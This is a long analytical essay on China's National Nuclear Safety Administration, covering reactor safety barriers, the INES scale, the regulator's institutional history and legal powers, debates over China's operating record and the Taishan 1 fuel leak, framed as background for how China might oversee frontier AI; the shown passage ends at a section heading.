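# China's nuclear safety regulator, the 2021 Taishan fuel damage, and what they suggest about oversight of advanced AI

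## Reactors, regulators and who does what in China

China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear reactors. It is unrelated to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has the same initials and looks after American warheads. The Chinese NNSA is part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (MEE), and most of the reactors it regulates belong to state-owned companies. In June 2021 it came under unusual scrutiny abroad, when news spread that some of the fuel in Taishan 1, a French-designed reactor on the coast of Guangdong province, was leaking.

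The Chinese government now has to work out how to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nuclear power is an obvious place to look for hints, because the state has spent four decades both expanding and regulating this hazardous technology. In 2026 the state-run newspaper Global Times reported that 65 nuclear units in China had operating licences and that the country led the world in units under construction.

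### How a reactor holds its radioactive material

Nearly all of China's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Their fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside sealed metal tubes called fuel rods, which are bundled into assemblies. According to World Nuclear News, in *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*, the core of Taishan 1 holds 241 assemblies of 265 rods each, a total of 63,865 rods.

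When a uranium nucleus splits, it gives off heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split other nuclei. Water carries the heat away. It typically enters the bottom of the core at about 285°C and leaves the top at close to 320°C, according to the annual report for 2024 from ASN, France's nuclear regulator until a merger in 2025. High pressure keeps the water liquid. Pumps drive it round a closed loop called the primary circuit, where it heats a separate body of water, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. In normal operation, the water that touches the fuel never reaches the turbine.

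Splitting uranium produces radioactive fragments, which are the main danger. Three barriers separate them from the outside world. The cladding, a metal tube around the fuel, keeps them inside the fuel rod. If the cladding fails, the primary circuit holds whatever escapes into the water. The containment, a concrete building around the whole circuit, is there to hold anything that escapes if the circuit breaks. Engineers call this layering defence in depth, a term that also covers the equipment and procedures meant to prevent accidents.

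The barriers can fail one at a time. A small hole in the cladding releases gases such as xenon and krypton into the cooling water, which makes the water more radioactive, but the water stays in a closed loop inside a concrete building. Reactors can run for a while in this state, so plants work to a coolant activity limit, the level of radioactivity in the primary circuit above which the operator must act or shut down. A separate off-site dose limit caps the radiation that people outside the plant may receive from it. A reactor can have far more gas in its coolant than usual while its neighbours receive almost no extra radiation. Coolant activity can still affect the off-site dose, because plants treat gas from the coolant and release some of it to the air under permit.

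### How the event scale works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that writes nuclear safety standards, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drew up a public scale for such events in 1990. *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes it as a tool for telling the public how much an event matters for safety. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, so a level 7 accident is nominally a million times worse than a level 1 anomaly. The examples below come from the IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

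| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957: a tank of high-activity waste exploded |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979: severe core damage |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, France, 1980: one channel of fuel melted, with no release off the site |
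| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire knocked out safety systems |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: a fault weakened the emergency power supply |
| 1 | Anomaly | A breach of operating limits |
| 0 | Deviation | An event with no safety significance |

An event can be rated even if it hurts no one, because officials consider the state of the barriers inside the plant and whether the layers of protection worked as they should, as well as harm to people and the environment. A breach of operating limits is the standard example of level 1, so whether the coolant stayed under its limit can decide whether a fuel leak is rated level 1 or level 0, which is below the scale.

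Each country rates its own events, and taking part is voluntary. The IAEA encourages members to share events that are rated level 2 or above or that attract international interest. It also warns against using the ratings to compare countries, because events at level 2 and above are too rare to support statistics and countries differ in how they report minor ones. This rules out the easiest test of the Chinese regulator, which would be to compare its number of rated events with France's or America's.

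### What a nuclear regulator does

A nuclear regulator writes safety rules, decides who may build and run a reactor, sends inspectors, and orders a shutdown when safety problems are serious enough. In China, a company needs separate approvals from the NNSA to choose a plant's site and to build, operate and decommission the plant.

China described the NNSA's other powers in a July 2024 report to fellow members of the Joint Convention, a treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste. The agency carries out routine, non-routine and daily inspections, and can send inspectors to construction sites and nuclear equipment factories. Licence holders have to keep records of defects and abnormal incidents. If a licence holder breaks the rules, the NNSA can issue a warning, set a deadline for repairs, suspend operations or revoke the licence. A company that neither accepts the penalty nor challenges it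 in court within the time limit faces a court order to comply.

These are the formal powers one would want a regulator to have, but they are much less useful if it is not independent. An independent regulator can make safety decisions that those who build, own or promote reactors cannot overrule.

The Joint Convention's requirement is narrower. Where one organisation both handles waste and regulates it, the country must ensure the "effective independence of the regulatory functions from other functions". A government can largely meet this requirement by keeping its regulator and its waste managers in separate organisations. China's 2024 report calls the NNSA independent and cites in support the laws that give the agency its duties. Those laws are good evidence that the NNSA is legally responsible for licensing reactors, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a senior official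 wants a reactor running by a certain date.

### The Chinese institutions and what each one wants

The State Council, China's cabinet, is at the top. It approves new reactor projects and the national plans behind them, and it sets the pace of construction. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, one of its executive meetings received the results of a nationwide safety inspection, approved nuclear plans running to 2020 and decided to "prudently resume" normal construction on the coast, according to the IAEA's *China* (2022), a country profile that rests largely on Chinese government material. The State Council has strong reasons to want reactors. Under its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, non-fossil sources were to supply about 20% of energy, and the country has promised to reach carbon neutrality by 2060. It also has a strong reason to want them safe, since a serious accident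 could stop the whole programme.

Two bodies beneath it are charged with expanding nuclear power, among other duties. The National Energy Administration, under the state planning commission, writes the development plans, sets the conditions for entering the business and comments on major projects. The China Atomic Energy Authority makes policy and standards for the industry and deals with foreign governments. It also leads national emergency management after a nuclear accident, so an industry body does a job that an outsider might expect the regulator to do.

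These promoters also have safety duties. Under Article 6 of the Nuclear Safety Law, adopted in 2017, the nuclear safety regulator supervises safety, the industry and energy departments handle safety matters within their remits, and a coordination mechanism links them. In 2015, the National Energy Administration, the NNSA and the agency for defence industry signed the same policy statement on safety culture. It is hard to tell from these texts alone whether the agencies share a commitment to safety or have blurred responsibility for it.

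The NNSA is better understood as the name under which part of the MEE regulates reactors than as an agency that reports to the ministry. The Chinese government's 2018 rule on the ministry's functions, departments and staffing, *生态环境部职能配置、内设机构和人员编制规定*, provides that the ministry keeps the NNSA's name for external use. Three of the ministry's departments are also the NNSA's departments. The first drafts laws, runs radiation monitoring and supervises equipment makers, the second covers power plants and research reactors, and the third covers fuel processing, waste and radioactive sources. Their directors and the ministry's chief engineer for nuclear safety may use the title of NNSA deputy director when they deal with outsiders. The head of the NNSA, Dong Baotong, is a vice-minister of the MEE, as World Nuclear News noted in *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*.

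Six regional offices carry out inspections, including one in Shenzhen, in the same province as Taishan. A technical centre affiliated with the ministry supports the reviews. Global Times reported that in 2026 the ministry set up separate departments for the safety of plants under construction and plants in operation.

The MEE, the regulator's parent ministry, does not build or own reactors, and its main job is controlling pollution. But the 2018 rule also puts it in charge of climate policy, and reactors help with that. The ministry therefore has a mild interest in seeing nuclear power grow, though a much weaker one than if it had money in a reactor.

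Most of China's nuclear plants belong to two state-owned groups, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN). CNNC has also supplied reactors, including the older units at Qinshan, south of Shanghai. State Power Investment Corporation (SPIC) has concentrated on importing and developing third-generation designs, the newer reactors with extra protection against severe accidents. China Huaneng Group, a general power company, has a smaller role. Like private utilities, all of these companies earn money when a reactor runs and lose it when a reactor stands idle. But the state owns them, so when the NNSA orders one of them to stop, one arm of the state is giving an order to another, and both ultimately answer to the State Council.

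### The NNSA since 1984

The government founded the NNSA in 1984, according to its 2019 white paper on nuclear safety, which China Daily published. Construction of Qinshan 1, the first nuclear power station that China designed and built itself, started in March 1985. The State Council issued its basic regulations on the safety of civil nuclear facilities in 1986, after construction had begun.

The regulator was first under the State Science and Technology Commission, according to ATOMICA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's online encyclopedia. ATOMICA dates the regulator's move to the environmental side of government to 1988, but 1998 is the usual date and looks right, because a reorganisation of central government that year raised the environment agency's rank and put the nuclear regulator inside it. The agency became the Ministry of Environmental Protection (MEP) in 2008, and China's *The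 Seventh National Report Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016) lists the regulator as "MEP (NNSA)". Another reorganisation in 2018 turned the ministry into the MEE, and the rule on nameplates and shared departments took effect on 1 August that year.

None of these moves put the NNSA under a body whose main task was to build reactors. Until Japan rebuilt its system in 2012, after Fukushima, its safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The NNSA has been a branch of the environmental bureaucracy for most of its history and has never been a ministry itself, and its standing has risen with that of its parent body.

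### Taishan

The Taishan plant has two EPRs, a large French pressurised water design with an output of 1,750 megawatts each. Framatome, a subsidiary of the French state utility EDF, designed them and supplies their fuel. The owner and operator is a joint venture, TNPJVC, in which CGN holds 51%, EDF 30% and the provincial Guangdong Energy Group 19%. Construction of unit 1 began in November 2009 and of unit 2 in April 2010. Unit 1 joined the grid in June 2018 and entered commercial operation that December, ahead of every other EPR, including those in Finland and France whose construction had begun earlier. Unit 2 followed in September 2019. When the fuel trouble began, no other operator had run an EPR commercially for longer. EDF, which knew the design well and had legal duties in France, was a minority shareholder in the joint venture.

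That arrangement is a large part of why outsiders know as much as they do about Taishan 1. It makes the case a rare chance to examine whether a regulator that is part of a ministry, in a state that owns most of the reactors and wants many more, can make their operators run them safely and be open when something goes wrong. If the case gives even a partial answer, the next question is how much that answer reveals about the way the same state would oversee frontier AI.

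## Two views of China's nuclear safety record

People disagreed about China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, before the leak at Taishan. Its defenders point to decades of operation without a serious accident. Critics say that it answers to a government that wants to build reactors quickly, and that outsiders have to rely on what it reports about the plants. Both sides use the same operating record, nearly all of which comes from Chinese officials and companies.

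### The operating record

Engineers measure operating experience in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The Chinese government's 2019 white paper put the mainland's total at more than 300 by June 2019, when 47 reactors were running. In April 2025 an environment ministry official put it at more than 600, according to CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international service. The two figures are consistent, since about 50 reactors running for nearly six years add about 300. China had 57 operating reactors in June 2025 by the IAEA's count, and 62 in August 2026 according to ECNS's *China's nuclear power capacity reaches 135 million kilowatts* (2026), so the total should now be about 700.

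Dong Baotong, the head of the NNSA, told a Chinese government press conference on 13 August 2026 that China had never had an event at level 2 or above on the INES scale. The NNSA made the same claim for 2017 in its annual report for that year (Chinese government, 2019), covering research reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and transport as well.

Minor events are much more common. The Chinese government counted 113 level 0 events for 2013–2015 in its 2016 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members review one another's safety reports. The number of units in commercial operation grew from 15 to 28 over those years, so each reactor averaged somewhat under two events a year. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) described a recent level 0 event, a water leak that maintenance staff at one plant repaired and mopped up while the unit stayed fully functional. Hong Kong's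 Security Bureau confirmed the rating.

French operators report events with higher ratings than Chinese operators do. In 2025, the operator of Gravelines, a plant with six reactors in northern France, notified ASNR, ASN's successor, of 11 level 1 events and one level 2 event. ASNR received the same numbers from the Centre-Val de Loire region, which has four nuclear plants. Even one level 2 event a year across France's 57 reactors would mean about 12 over 700 reactor-years, and China reports none.

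Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Chinese plants are much younger than Gravelines, which started up in the early 1980s, and they may be better run. Chinese operators may also report less, or Chinese officials may rate events more leniently. The IAEA's warning against comparing countries by their ratings applies here, because we can't determine from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

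The other main source of numbers is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the industry's own body, which collects performance data from its members. It uses 14 indicators and a composite index with a top score of 100. The indicators cover nuclear safety, power generation, equipment reliability and industrial safety, according to China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks* (2022). Twelve Chinese units had full marks in 2018, according to the government's white paper. By 2023, 33 of 54 units had them, according to *China Country Review* (2025), a presentation from WNTI, a nuclear transport trade body. The China Nuclear Energy Association, an industry group, put the 2025 figure at more than 40, according to the trade site Seetao's *China's nuclear power safety operation continues to maintain international advanced level* (2026). China National Nuclear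 Power, a large operator, reported an average score of 98.84 and full marks for 22 of its units in its *2025 可持续发展报告* (2026).

In August 2026 the Chinese government claimed that China had ranked first in the world on the composite index for ten years running. But it described China's average score and its share of units with full marks only as among the world's best, so it is unclear which measure China ranked first on. It may be the number of units with full marks, which would favour a large fleet.

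I wouldn't dismiss the WANO scores, because badly run plants probably wouldn't do so well on so many indicators for so long.

But operators supply the data, WANO does not normally publish individual plants' scores, and the composite score measures electricity production as well as safety.

China's reactors also ran at 89.1% of their maximum output in 2025, according to the government, compared with a world average of 83.7% in World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). A plant can't reach 89% if it keeps breaking down, but it might, at least for a while, if its owner is reluctant to stop for repairs.

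### The favourable view

The defenders start with the record. At the August 2026 press conference, Dong said the industry's rapid growth had made these results hard to achieve. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks fast growth must lead to an accident. In a 2018 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Mark Hibbs noted that China had gone from three operating reactors to 38 in under twenty years. He also reported that outside experts in government and industry generally expected China to go on managing its programme successfully. They based that expectation on China's success up to then, so it adds little evidence beyond the record.

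A second premise is that the reactors are new. China had 28 units in commercial operation at the end of 2015 and 59 at the end of 2025, so more than half have started up within the past decade. New reactors have fewer worn parts and usually better safety systems, but their crews are also less experienced. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island had been in commercial operation for three months, and the one that exploded at Chernobyl for about two years. The Fukushima reactors, however, were more than 30 years old.

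The third premise is standardisation. Of the 53 units under construction or approved at the end of 2025, 33 were Hualong Ones, a Chinese third-generation design. The design has entered serial construction, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026). When builders repeat a design, they get better at building it, the regulator has fewer new things to review, and a lesson from one plant applies to the others.

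This is a good argument about the next fleet, but it doesn't explain the record so far. China bought its earlier reactors from several countries. When other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety reviewed its programme in 2014, they listed the mixture of reactor types and standards as a challenge for the regulator. The Chinese government replied that the mixture had given its inspectors wide experience. The first Hualong One entered commercial operation only in 2021, so the design accounts for a small part of the 700 reactor-years. Standardisation also means that a flaw in a common design affects every plant that uses it.

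Defenders can also cite foreign reviewers. The leader of an IAEA mission in July 2025 called the NNSA's use of technology an example for other regulators, but warned that growth would require many more staff. A month earlier, the leader of an IAEA team at the new San'ao plant praised the management's commitment to safe operation. Their opinions are informed by visits and questioning, though China invited both teams.

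### The critical view

The best-known Chinese critic is He Zuoxiu, a theoretical physicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Guardian's *China warned over ‘insane’ plans for new nuclear power plants* (2015) notes that he had long sided with the government on controversial issues, including the crackdown on the Falun Gong religious group.

He Zuoxiu objected mainly to the pace of expansion. He told the newspaper that China had two voices on nuclear energy, one that put safety first and one that put development first. China then planned to have 58 gigawatts of reactors by 2020 and eventually 120 to 200, which he called "insane". He wanted China to finish the plants already approved or under construction, run them safely for a few decades, and only then expand again. The risks he listed included corruption and poor management. He particularly opposed inland plants, because an accident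 there could contaminate rivers that hundreds of millions of people depend on.

A 2011 Carnegie Endowment commentary traced the problem to politics, arguing that China lacked effective checks on nuclear interest groups. As evidence, it cited a science ministry plan from July 2011, four months after the government had stopped approving reactors because of Fukushima. The plan called for mastering the AP1000, an American reactor design not yet in operation anywhere, and completing a demonstration plant for a larger Chinese version, the CAP1400, by 2015.

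Neither plan ran to schedule. In its 2016 report to the Convention, the government still listed the start of construction on the CAP1400 as a future step. The fleet was due to reach 58 gigawatts by the end of 2020, but it had reached only 62 by the end of 2025. China has therefore built more slowly than the critics feared, which supports the defenders' case a little. It would support their case more if the regulator had caused the delay, but at least some of the delay came from engineering problems, such as those with the first AP1000s. The pace may also pick up. According to ECNS, the government expects about 110 gigawatts by 2030, up from 66 in August 2026.

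He Zuoxiu also alleged that several planned inland plants, including Pengze in Jiangxi and Taohuajiang in Hunan, had cheated in their environmental assessments and that the NNSA had done nothing about it. If true, this is the most damaging allegation any critic has made, but his article offers no evidence for it.

The critics' second premise is that China is short of experienced people. He Zuoxiu thought that Chinese technicians were good designers but had less design and management experience than their Japanese counterparts. This is the critics' best-supported premise, because people who admire the regulator also accept it. The foreign reviewers of 2014 noted that its teams included many young people without much experience, and the IAEA team discussed the shortage of staff with Chinese officials in 2025 as one of two policy issues.

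The third is secrecy. In 2011 He Zuoxiu complained that nobody had published how strong an earthquake China's plants could withstand, according to AsiaNews' *China unable to guarantee the safety of its nuclear plants*. He wanted the government to release the plants' safety data, along with their fuel and maintenance costs. In 2025 the ministry official quoted by CGTN said that every Chinese plant stood far from earthquake-prone areas, whereas He Zuoxiu had claimed that China was about as exposed to natural disasters as Japan. An outsider could largely settle this disagreement with two numbers for each site: the strongest shaking that geologists expect and the strongest that the plant can withstand.

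The most detailed recent evidence comes from the NNSA's own reports. Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, reviewed those from 2011 to 2024 and found more than 200 cases of poor construction or faulty equipment, according to an April 2026 article in the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, *교도 “중 원전서 200건 이상 결함 확인, ‘기술력·안전 의식 부족탓’”*. At Hongyanhe, in the north-east, a tank that supplies emergency cooling water had buckled because the builders had not followed the drawings, and the NNSA blamed a lack of safety awareness. Tests at Ningde in 2011 found leaking heat-transfer tubes, and the same kind of problem later appeared at four other plants. At Taishan, some concrete was weaker than the standard required. Workers at Fuqing left foreign objects inside a reactor.

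Japanese specialists told Kyodo that serious accidents could have followed if the plants had operated with such defects undetected. But the regulator did detect them, ordered the industry to tighten its safety measures, and described the cases in reports that a foreign journalist could read. That is much of what one wants from a regulator. The evidence is limited for both sides because outsiders can't tell how many defects the inspectors missed or left out of the reports.

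### He Zuoxiu's accident forecast

He Zuoxiu went further than other critics by giving a date for a nuclear disaster. His early-2010s article, *Chinese nuclear disaster “highly probable” by 2030*, started from the worldwide record of 23 core melts in 14,767 reactor-years of operation. That is one melt in every 642 reactor-years (he printed 624, apparently by mistake), about 31 times the rate of one in 20,000 that designers were supposed to achieve. Human error caused 17 of the 23 melts. Without those, the rate was one in 2,461, still about eight times the design figure.

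To apply this to China, he doubled 2,461 to 4,922, for reasons the English version of the article doesn't explain, and divided by the 71 reactors China planned to have by 2020. The result was a major accident within 69 years. He thought this was too optimistic, because countries tend to have their accidents early. Japan had accumulated 1,442 reactor-years before Fukushima, which pointed to a Chinese accident around 2050, but the United States had accumulated only 267 before Three Mile Island. He argued that if China built 30 reactors of untested design, the American figure was the better guide, and an accident was most likely between 2020 and 2030.

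The forecast has several faults. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five reactor cores, so a count of 23 must include much smaller events. Counting only those five gives one meltdown in about 2,950 reactor-years. The American and Soviet figures come from countries that had accidents early, while France, as he wrote, had run reactors for 1,519 reactor-years without a major accident. China had 47 reactors in mid-2019, far short of 71. He also described Taishan as using an adapted Chinese submarine reactor, but its design is French.

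The period he gave doesn't end until 2030, but China passed 267 reactor-years before mid-2019. It is now about halfway to the Japanese figure, which it should reach in the mid-2030s.

### How much a clean record can show

He Zuoxiu's critics could reply that China has simply proved him wrong. A little statistics shows why 700 reactor-years can't do that.

Suppose core-damage accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of r per reactor-year. The chance of having none in N reactor-years is then e^(−rN). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives ln(20)/N, the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record. Because ln(20) is almost exactly 3, the 95% upper bound on the rate after no accidents in N reactor-years is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

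For China, N is about 700, so the bound is 3/700, or about one accident per 233 reactor-years. At that rate, China's 62 operating reactors would have an accident about every four years. Hardly anyone believes the true rate is that high, but the clean record alone doesn't show that it is lower.

The same formula shows how well the record separates He Zuoxiu's various figures.

| If the true rate were one core melt in ... | Chance of a clean record over 700 reactor-years |
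|---|---|
| 20,000 reactor-years (the design requirement he cited) | 97% |
| 2,461 (his world figure without human error) | 75% |
| 642 (his full world figure) | 34% |
| 267 (the American experience before Three Mile Island) | 7% |

The clean record counts against the last row, and so against the forecast of an accident by 2030, but it has little bearing on the other rows. If Chinese reactors had accidents at the rate He Zuoxiu's full count suggested for the world's reactors, China would still have had a one in three chance of getting this far without one. Someone who initially thought that rate and the design requirement equally likely should now favour the design requirement by about three to one.

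Waiting for a longer record will not help much. China would need 60,000 reactor-years without an accident to bring the upper bound down to one in 20,000, which would take 100 reactors 600 years. Dong expects nearly 100 licensed units by 2030, when the total should be a little over 1,000 reactor-years. The bound for each reactor will then be lower, but because there will be more reactors, the bound for the whole country will stay at a little under 0.3 accidents a year.

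The calculation also treats reactor-years as independent, but one event can damage several reactors, as the tsunami did when it destroyed three at Fukushima. Most of China's experience comes from older designs, so it is a weaker guide to the Hualong Ones now under construction.

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether a plant is getting safer or less safe, but small leaks, failed pumps and breached limits happen often enough to do so. Outsiders can learn from these minor events only if operators report them honestly and the regulator publishes the reports.

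### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that China has had no serious reactor accident. They differ over the regulator, and on four points.

The critics doubt the NNSA's independence because they believe the state will put growth ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. The defenders believe the law and the NNSA's authority are enough to prevent that. The operating record doesn't show which side is right, because good operators under a weak regulator could have an equally clean record for decades. Better evidence would be cases in which the NNSA stopped a builder or an operator even though doing so significantly hurt the state's interests.

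In its white paper, the government promised the most advanced technology and the strictest rules. He Zuoxiu wrote that Chinese designers often cut back on safety to save money, and that earthquake protection had been weaker than in Japan. These claims are specific enough to test against the rules and foreign reviewers' findings. The 2014 reviewers worried that inspectors had to work with several sets of standards at once, which is a different concern from low standards.

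The two sides are closest on the regulator's capacity. Defenders say it is keeping up and critics disagree, but both agree that the 58 more reactors under construction or approved will need many more inspectors.

Openness matters most, because it limits what anyone can know about the other three. It is reasonable to think that China runs its reactors well but is too secretive about them. The published record fits this view. Officials are quick to announce that there have been no level 2 events, but much slower to publish the plant-by-plant data that would let outsiders check. China's report for the 2026 review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026) was also late, one of only eleven that missed the deadline. That is a small fault, and the Chinese account of the meeting, gmt8press' *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026), describes warm approval from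 the other members.

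## Whether the regulator can refuse the builders

The clean operating record can't show whether the NNSA could stop a state company from building or running a reactor that the government wants. China's nuclear laws, and the times when the country stopped building reactors, are better evidence.

### What independence requires

The usual standard for judging a regulator's independence is the IAEA's GSR Part 1, *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*. It allows a regulator to be part of the government, but the government must make sure that the regulator is "effectively independent" in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence it. The regulator must have enough authority, competent staff and money. It must also be free from political and economic pressure, be able to report to the highest levels of government, and have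 no duties that conflict with safety.

An outsider can judge whether the regulator can refuse the builders by asking five questions. Does the law give the regulator the decision? Do the bodies that promote reactors have power over it? Who controls its money and its leaders' careers? Can it stop work? Can it publish what it finds?

### The two nuclear laws

On paper, the NNSA has had authority over licences for forty years. Regulations issued in 1986 gave it the power to supervise nuclear facilities "independently", to issue and revoke licences, and to investigate accidents. But the State Council, China's cabinet, could rewrite those regulations by itself. The Nuclear Safety Law, which the legislature's standing committee adopted in September 2017, gave the NNSA's authority a firmer legal basis, and Article 4 lists "independent regulation" among the law's principles. Neither this law nor the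 later one covers military facilities, whose rules the State Council and the Central Military Commission write separately.

The Atomic Energy Law, in force since 15 January 2026, is a framework for the whole nuclear sector. NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) traces the effort to pass it back to the legislative plan of the standing committee that sat from 1993 to 1998.

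The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the China Atomic Energy Authority, which both exist partly to develop the nuclear industry, drafted China's Atomic Energy Law. Zhang Kejian, a vice-minister of the ministry and head of the authority, presented the draft to legislators in April 2024. According to the Chinese government's official gazette, he said that the drafters wanted to regulate and promote the nuclear industry and to coordinate development with safety. Officials from the authority and the justice ministry then sat in on three of the committee meetings that went through the draft article by article. The gazette doesn't list anyone from the NNSA at those meetings. The NNSA and its parent ministry probably had a chance to comment on the draft, because the justice ministry had consulted central departments widely.

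The finished law shows some signs of this. Article 38 repeats the principle of independent regulation, but assigns nuclear safety regulation to both the NNSA and the nuclear industry department, "within their respective remits". Article 6 of the 2017 law gave that job to the NNSA alone. The practical effect may be small, because the industry department already looked after nuclear materials and their security. A separate article, which legislators added at some departments' request, also leaves the siting, design, construction and operation of reactors to existing laws, and so to the NNSA's licences. Still, if the two bodies ever disagree about who is in charge of a safety question, the industry department now has a better legal argument than before.

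The industry side's broad role is not new. According to ATOMICA's description of the system as of 2011, the China Atomic Energy Authority held most of the duties that Japan divided among a planning commission, a safety commission and a safety agency, although the NNSA's tasks included reviewing operating licences.

The Chinese government also wrote its priorities into the law. Under Article 3, everyone in the nuclear field must uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and coordinate development with safety. Article 27 commits the state to developing nuclear power "actively, safely and in an orderly way". Article 28 leaves approval of the development plan and each new plant with the State Council.

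The NNSA has no formal say over how many reactors China builds. This is compatible with the IAEA standard, since a country's government decides how much nuclear power it wants. The regulator only has to be able to say that a particular reactor isn't safe enough. But when the NNSA says so, it will disappoint the officials who set the target for new reactors, among others.

### From site to operation

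The NNSA's strongest power is that a company needs its approval to move from one stage of a project to the next. The 2017 law sets out the stages as follows.

| Stage | What the operator submits | What the NNSA decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | A safety analysis of the site | Whether to issue a favourable review opinion |
| Construction | A preliminary safety analysis, an environmental assessment and quality assurance documents | Whether to grant a construction licence, valid for up to ten years |
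| First loading of fuel, then operation | A final safety analysis, quality assurance documents and an emergency plan | Whether to grant an operating licence, valid for the plant's design lifetime |
| Running past the design lifetime | An application five years before the licence expires, with proof that the plant still meets the standards | Whether the plant may continue |
| Decommissioning | A safety analysis, an environmental assessment and quality assurance documents | Whether the work may begin |

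Several legal provisions protect the NNSA's judgement. It must license an applicant that meets the requirements within twenty days of finishing its technical review, but the law sets no deadline for the review itself. It has to give the technical work to a body that has no conflict of interest with the applicant. Before it licenses construction or operation, it must consult other central departments and the provincial government, which have three months to reply but no legal veto. Operators also need its permission to change a plant's operating limits after licensing, which matters for the later dispute over limits at Taishan.

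The order of approvals makes it harder for the NNSA to refuse a project. The State Council, China's cabinet, normally approves a project after the site review and before the construction licence. If the NNSA then refused the licence, it would be saying that the cabinet had approved an unsafe plant. By the time fuel arrives, the company has also spent billions of dollars. Refusing is easiest at the site stage, before anyone senior has publicly committed to the project. Outsiders are also least likely to hear about a refusal then, so the NNSA may well have blocked more projects than they know about.

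The cabinet also approves reactors in batches. China Daily's *8 new nuclear reactors given full approval* (2026) reported the approval of eight units, six of them Hualong Ones, as the first batch of the new five-year plan. Li Jinkai, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told the newspaper that such projects also help to promote investment and stabilise the economy. A regulator that delayed one of these reactors would therefore also be delaying part of the government's economic policy.

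### Stopping work that has started

The NNSA can use licensing as leverage only when a company needs a licence. At other times, it relies on inspection. Under Article 72 of the 2017 law, inspectors can enter a site, read records, question staff and demand corrections on the spot.

The law gives the regulator surprisingly little power to close a site quickly. When an operator fails to set up proper quality assurance, for example, the NNSA first orders it to correct the fault and issues a warning. Article 77 provides for an order to halt construction or suspend operations only if the company refuses. Article 79 follows the same sequence even for a company that runs a reactor without a licence. For some other breaches, such as skipping the periodic safety assessment, the penalty article doesn't mention a halt.

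The 1986 regulations fill much of this gap. They let the NNSA, when necessary, order an operator to stop any activity that endangers safety, without waiting for it to disobey. The NNSA can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but it has to rely on an older, lower-ranking text.

Officials can also be punished for being too lenient. The 2017 law provides for disciplinary action against those who neglect their duties, and the Atomic Energy Law does the same for those who discover a violation and do nothing about it. This should help an inspector stand up to a plant manager. It helps the head of the NNSA much less, because the people who would discipline him are the ones who might have wanted the leniency.

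### Rank, money and careers

A Chinese state body can't normally give orders to another of equal rank. The NNSA's Dong Baotong is a vice-minister, and so was Zhang Kejian when he presented the Atomic Energy Law as head of the China Atomic Energy Authority. The chairman of CNNC conventionally holds vice-ministerial rank too.

Dong therefore outranks the manager of any plant, and the law gives him powers over the companies regardless of their chairmen's rank. But he and the chairmen have the same rank, and a dispute between them can go up to the State Council, which also approved the plant.

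In its early years the regulator was closer to the top of government. An undated chart, *Organisation of Nuclear Affairs under the State Council of China*, shows a leading group on nuclear power under Li Peng, then a vice-premier, which dates it to the mid-1980s. The head of the NNSA was one of Li's deputies in the group, alongside vice-ministers from the nuclear, machine-building and power ministries. This gave the regulator the access to senior leaders that the IAEA recommends, but it also put the regulator's head on the committee responsible for getting the plants built, which is the sort of conflict the IAEA warns against.

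The NNSA is weakest on money and appointments. It is part of the environment ministry, so it depends on the ministry's budget and on the number of posts the central government allows. Neither nuclear law gives its head a fixed term or any protection against dismissal. The Party leadership and the State Council choose vice-ministers and can move them.

Li Ganjie, who ran the NNSA at the time of Fukushima, became environment minister in 2017 and headed the Party's Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments, from 2023 to 2025. His rise suggests that the leadership takes the NNSA post seriously and gives it to capable people. It also means that an ambitious head of the NNSA knows his next job depends on the leaders he might have to disappoint.

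### Who may tell the public

Article 63 of the 2017 law requires the NNSA to disclose its licensing decisions and inspection reports, the overall state of safety, and information about accidents. Without this requirement, the Kyodo journalists who counted construction defects in the NNSA's annual reports would have had much less information.

There are two important limits. First, Article 69 leaves anything that involves state or trade secrets to separate rules, and the operators are state companies in a strategic industry. Second, the trend is towards more secrecy. When the legislature was considering the Atomic Energy Law, some members called the nuclear industry a cornerstone of national security and asked for clearer secrecy requirements. The final text requires organisations that do classified nuclear work to tighten their protection of secrets.

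The other limit applies in an emergency, when independent information would be most valuable. Under Article 60, the nuclear industry department or an authority chosen by the province releases information about the emergency response. The NNSA receives the operator's report, but the law doesn't give the NNSA the job of informing the public. The State Council, or a body it authorises, investigates the accident afterwards. The Atomic Energy Law forbids anyone to delay, conceal or falsify the report of a nuclear accident, which helps the government find out what has happened but doesn't guarantee that the public will.

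### The advice of January 2011

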